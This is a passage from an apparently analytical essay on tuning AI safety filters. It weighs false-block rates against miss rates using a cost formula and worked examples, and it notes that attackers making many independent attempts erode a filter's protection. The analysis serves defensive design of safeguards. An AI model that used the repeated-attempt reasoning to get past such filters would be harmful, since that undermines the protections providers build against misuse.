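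A stricter threshold gives less protection against attackers who can keep trying. If a provider lowers the filter's threshold and cuts the miss rate from 5% to 1%, an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts still has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once, down from 92%. When a certified filter correctly blocks a request, it also blocks every variation in that request's protected set, however many the attacker tries. Extra false blocks are therefore easier to justify for a certificate than for a stricter threshold, as long as the protected set covers the variations that attackers actually use.

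### When does a high false-block rate make sense?

The most serious objection to a strict limit on false alarms is that a miss by an AI filter may do far more harm than a software bug. High stakes alone don't justify more false alarms, because a missed error in flight software can also kill hundreds of people, and Airbus still accepted none. The higher stakes led its engineers to work harder at removing false alarms. But Airbus could delay a release until the analysis was good enough, while a provider with a live filter has to decide now whether it prefers false alarms or misses.

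A simple formula makes the choice explicit. Let m be the miss rate, B the average cost of a false block and M the average cost of a miss. The expected cost per request is

(1 − p)fB + pmM.

*A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) describes a similar measure for intrusion detection that adds the cost of operating the system to the damage from missed attacks. It cautions that the calculation may require an estimate of how common unknown attacks are.

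Suppose a provider can choose between a lenient filter, with a false-block rate of 0.05% and a miss rate of 5%, and a strict one, with 5% and 1%. With 1 harmful request in 10,000, the strict filter blocks about 49,500 more harmless requests per million and stops 4 more harmful ones. It is the better choice only if one miss costs more than about 12,400 false blocks. In general, the stricter filter is justified if

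M/B > (1 − p)/p × (increase in f)/(decrease in m).

If a false block costs a user $1 in lost time, the average miss has to cost more than about $12,400. This average includes misses that lead to nothing because the person loses interest or lacks the skill to use the answer. The average is probably below $12,400 for help with a clumsy phishing email, but it could easily be higher for help with a biological weapon. If 1 miss in 100,000 contributed to an attack that did $10 billion of damage, the average miss would cost $100,000. These amounts are illustrations, and nobody knows the real probability.

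If a fallback model reduces the cost of a false block to a quarter, the average miss has to cost only about $3,100 to justify the strict filter. This supports Anthropic's decision to release Fable 5 with broad filters and a fallback model, at least for a short time.

The formula also shows how bad a provider's settings imply a miss is, compared with a false alarm. Kramár and colleagues give the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the miss rate. Because harmless requests are far more numerous than harmful ones, these weights imply that one miss is about as bad as 1,000 false alarms if 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and as bad as 100,000 if 1 in a million is. However, Kramár and colleagues don't present the weights as a measure of how bad each error is.

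The cost of a false block depends partly on the provider's rules. In September 2026 Anthropic charged customers for some requests that its safeguards blocked before the model had produced any output. The charge applied to biology, distillation and the development of advanced language models, where the company says its false-positive rates are lowest, and it was meant to disrupt coordinated attacks. A harmless customer whose request is blocked in these fields loses money as well as time. Losses to society, such as research that nobody carries out, also belong in B, although they're much harder to estimate.

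A strict filter is easiest to justify when the provider applies it only to the dangerous subject. Suppose that 1% of all requests concern pathogens, and that these include all the harmful requests in the example. Within that subject, 1 request in 100 is harmful instead of 1 in 10,000. The strict filter then blocks only about 490 more harmless requests per million requests overall and still stops the same 4 harmful ones. It is justified if a miss does about 120 times as much harm as a false block, rather than 12,400 times. The provider needs a reliable way to recognise the subject, and the extra false blocks all fall on people who study pathogens for good reasons.
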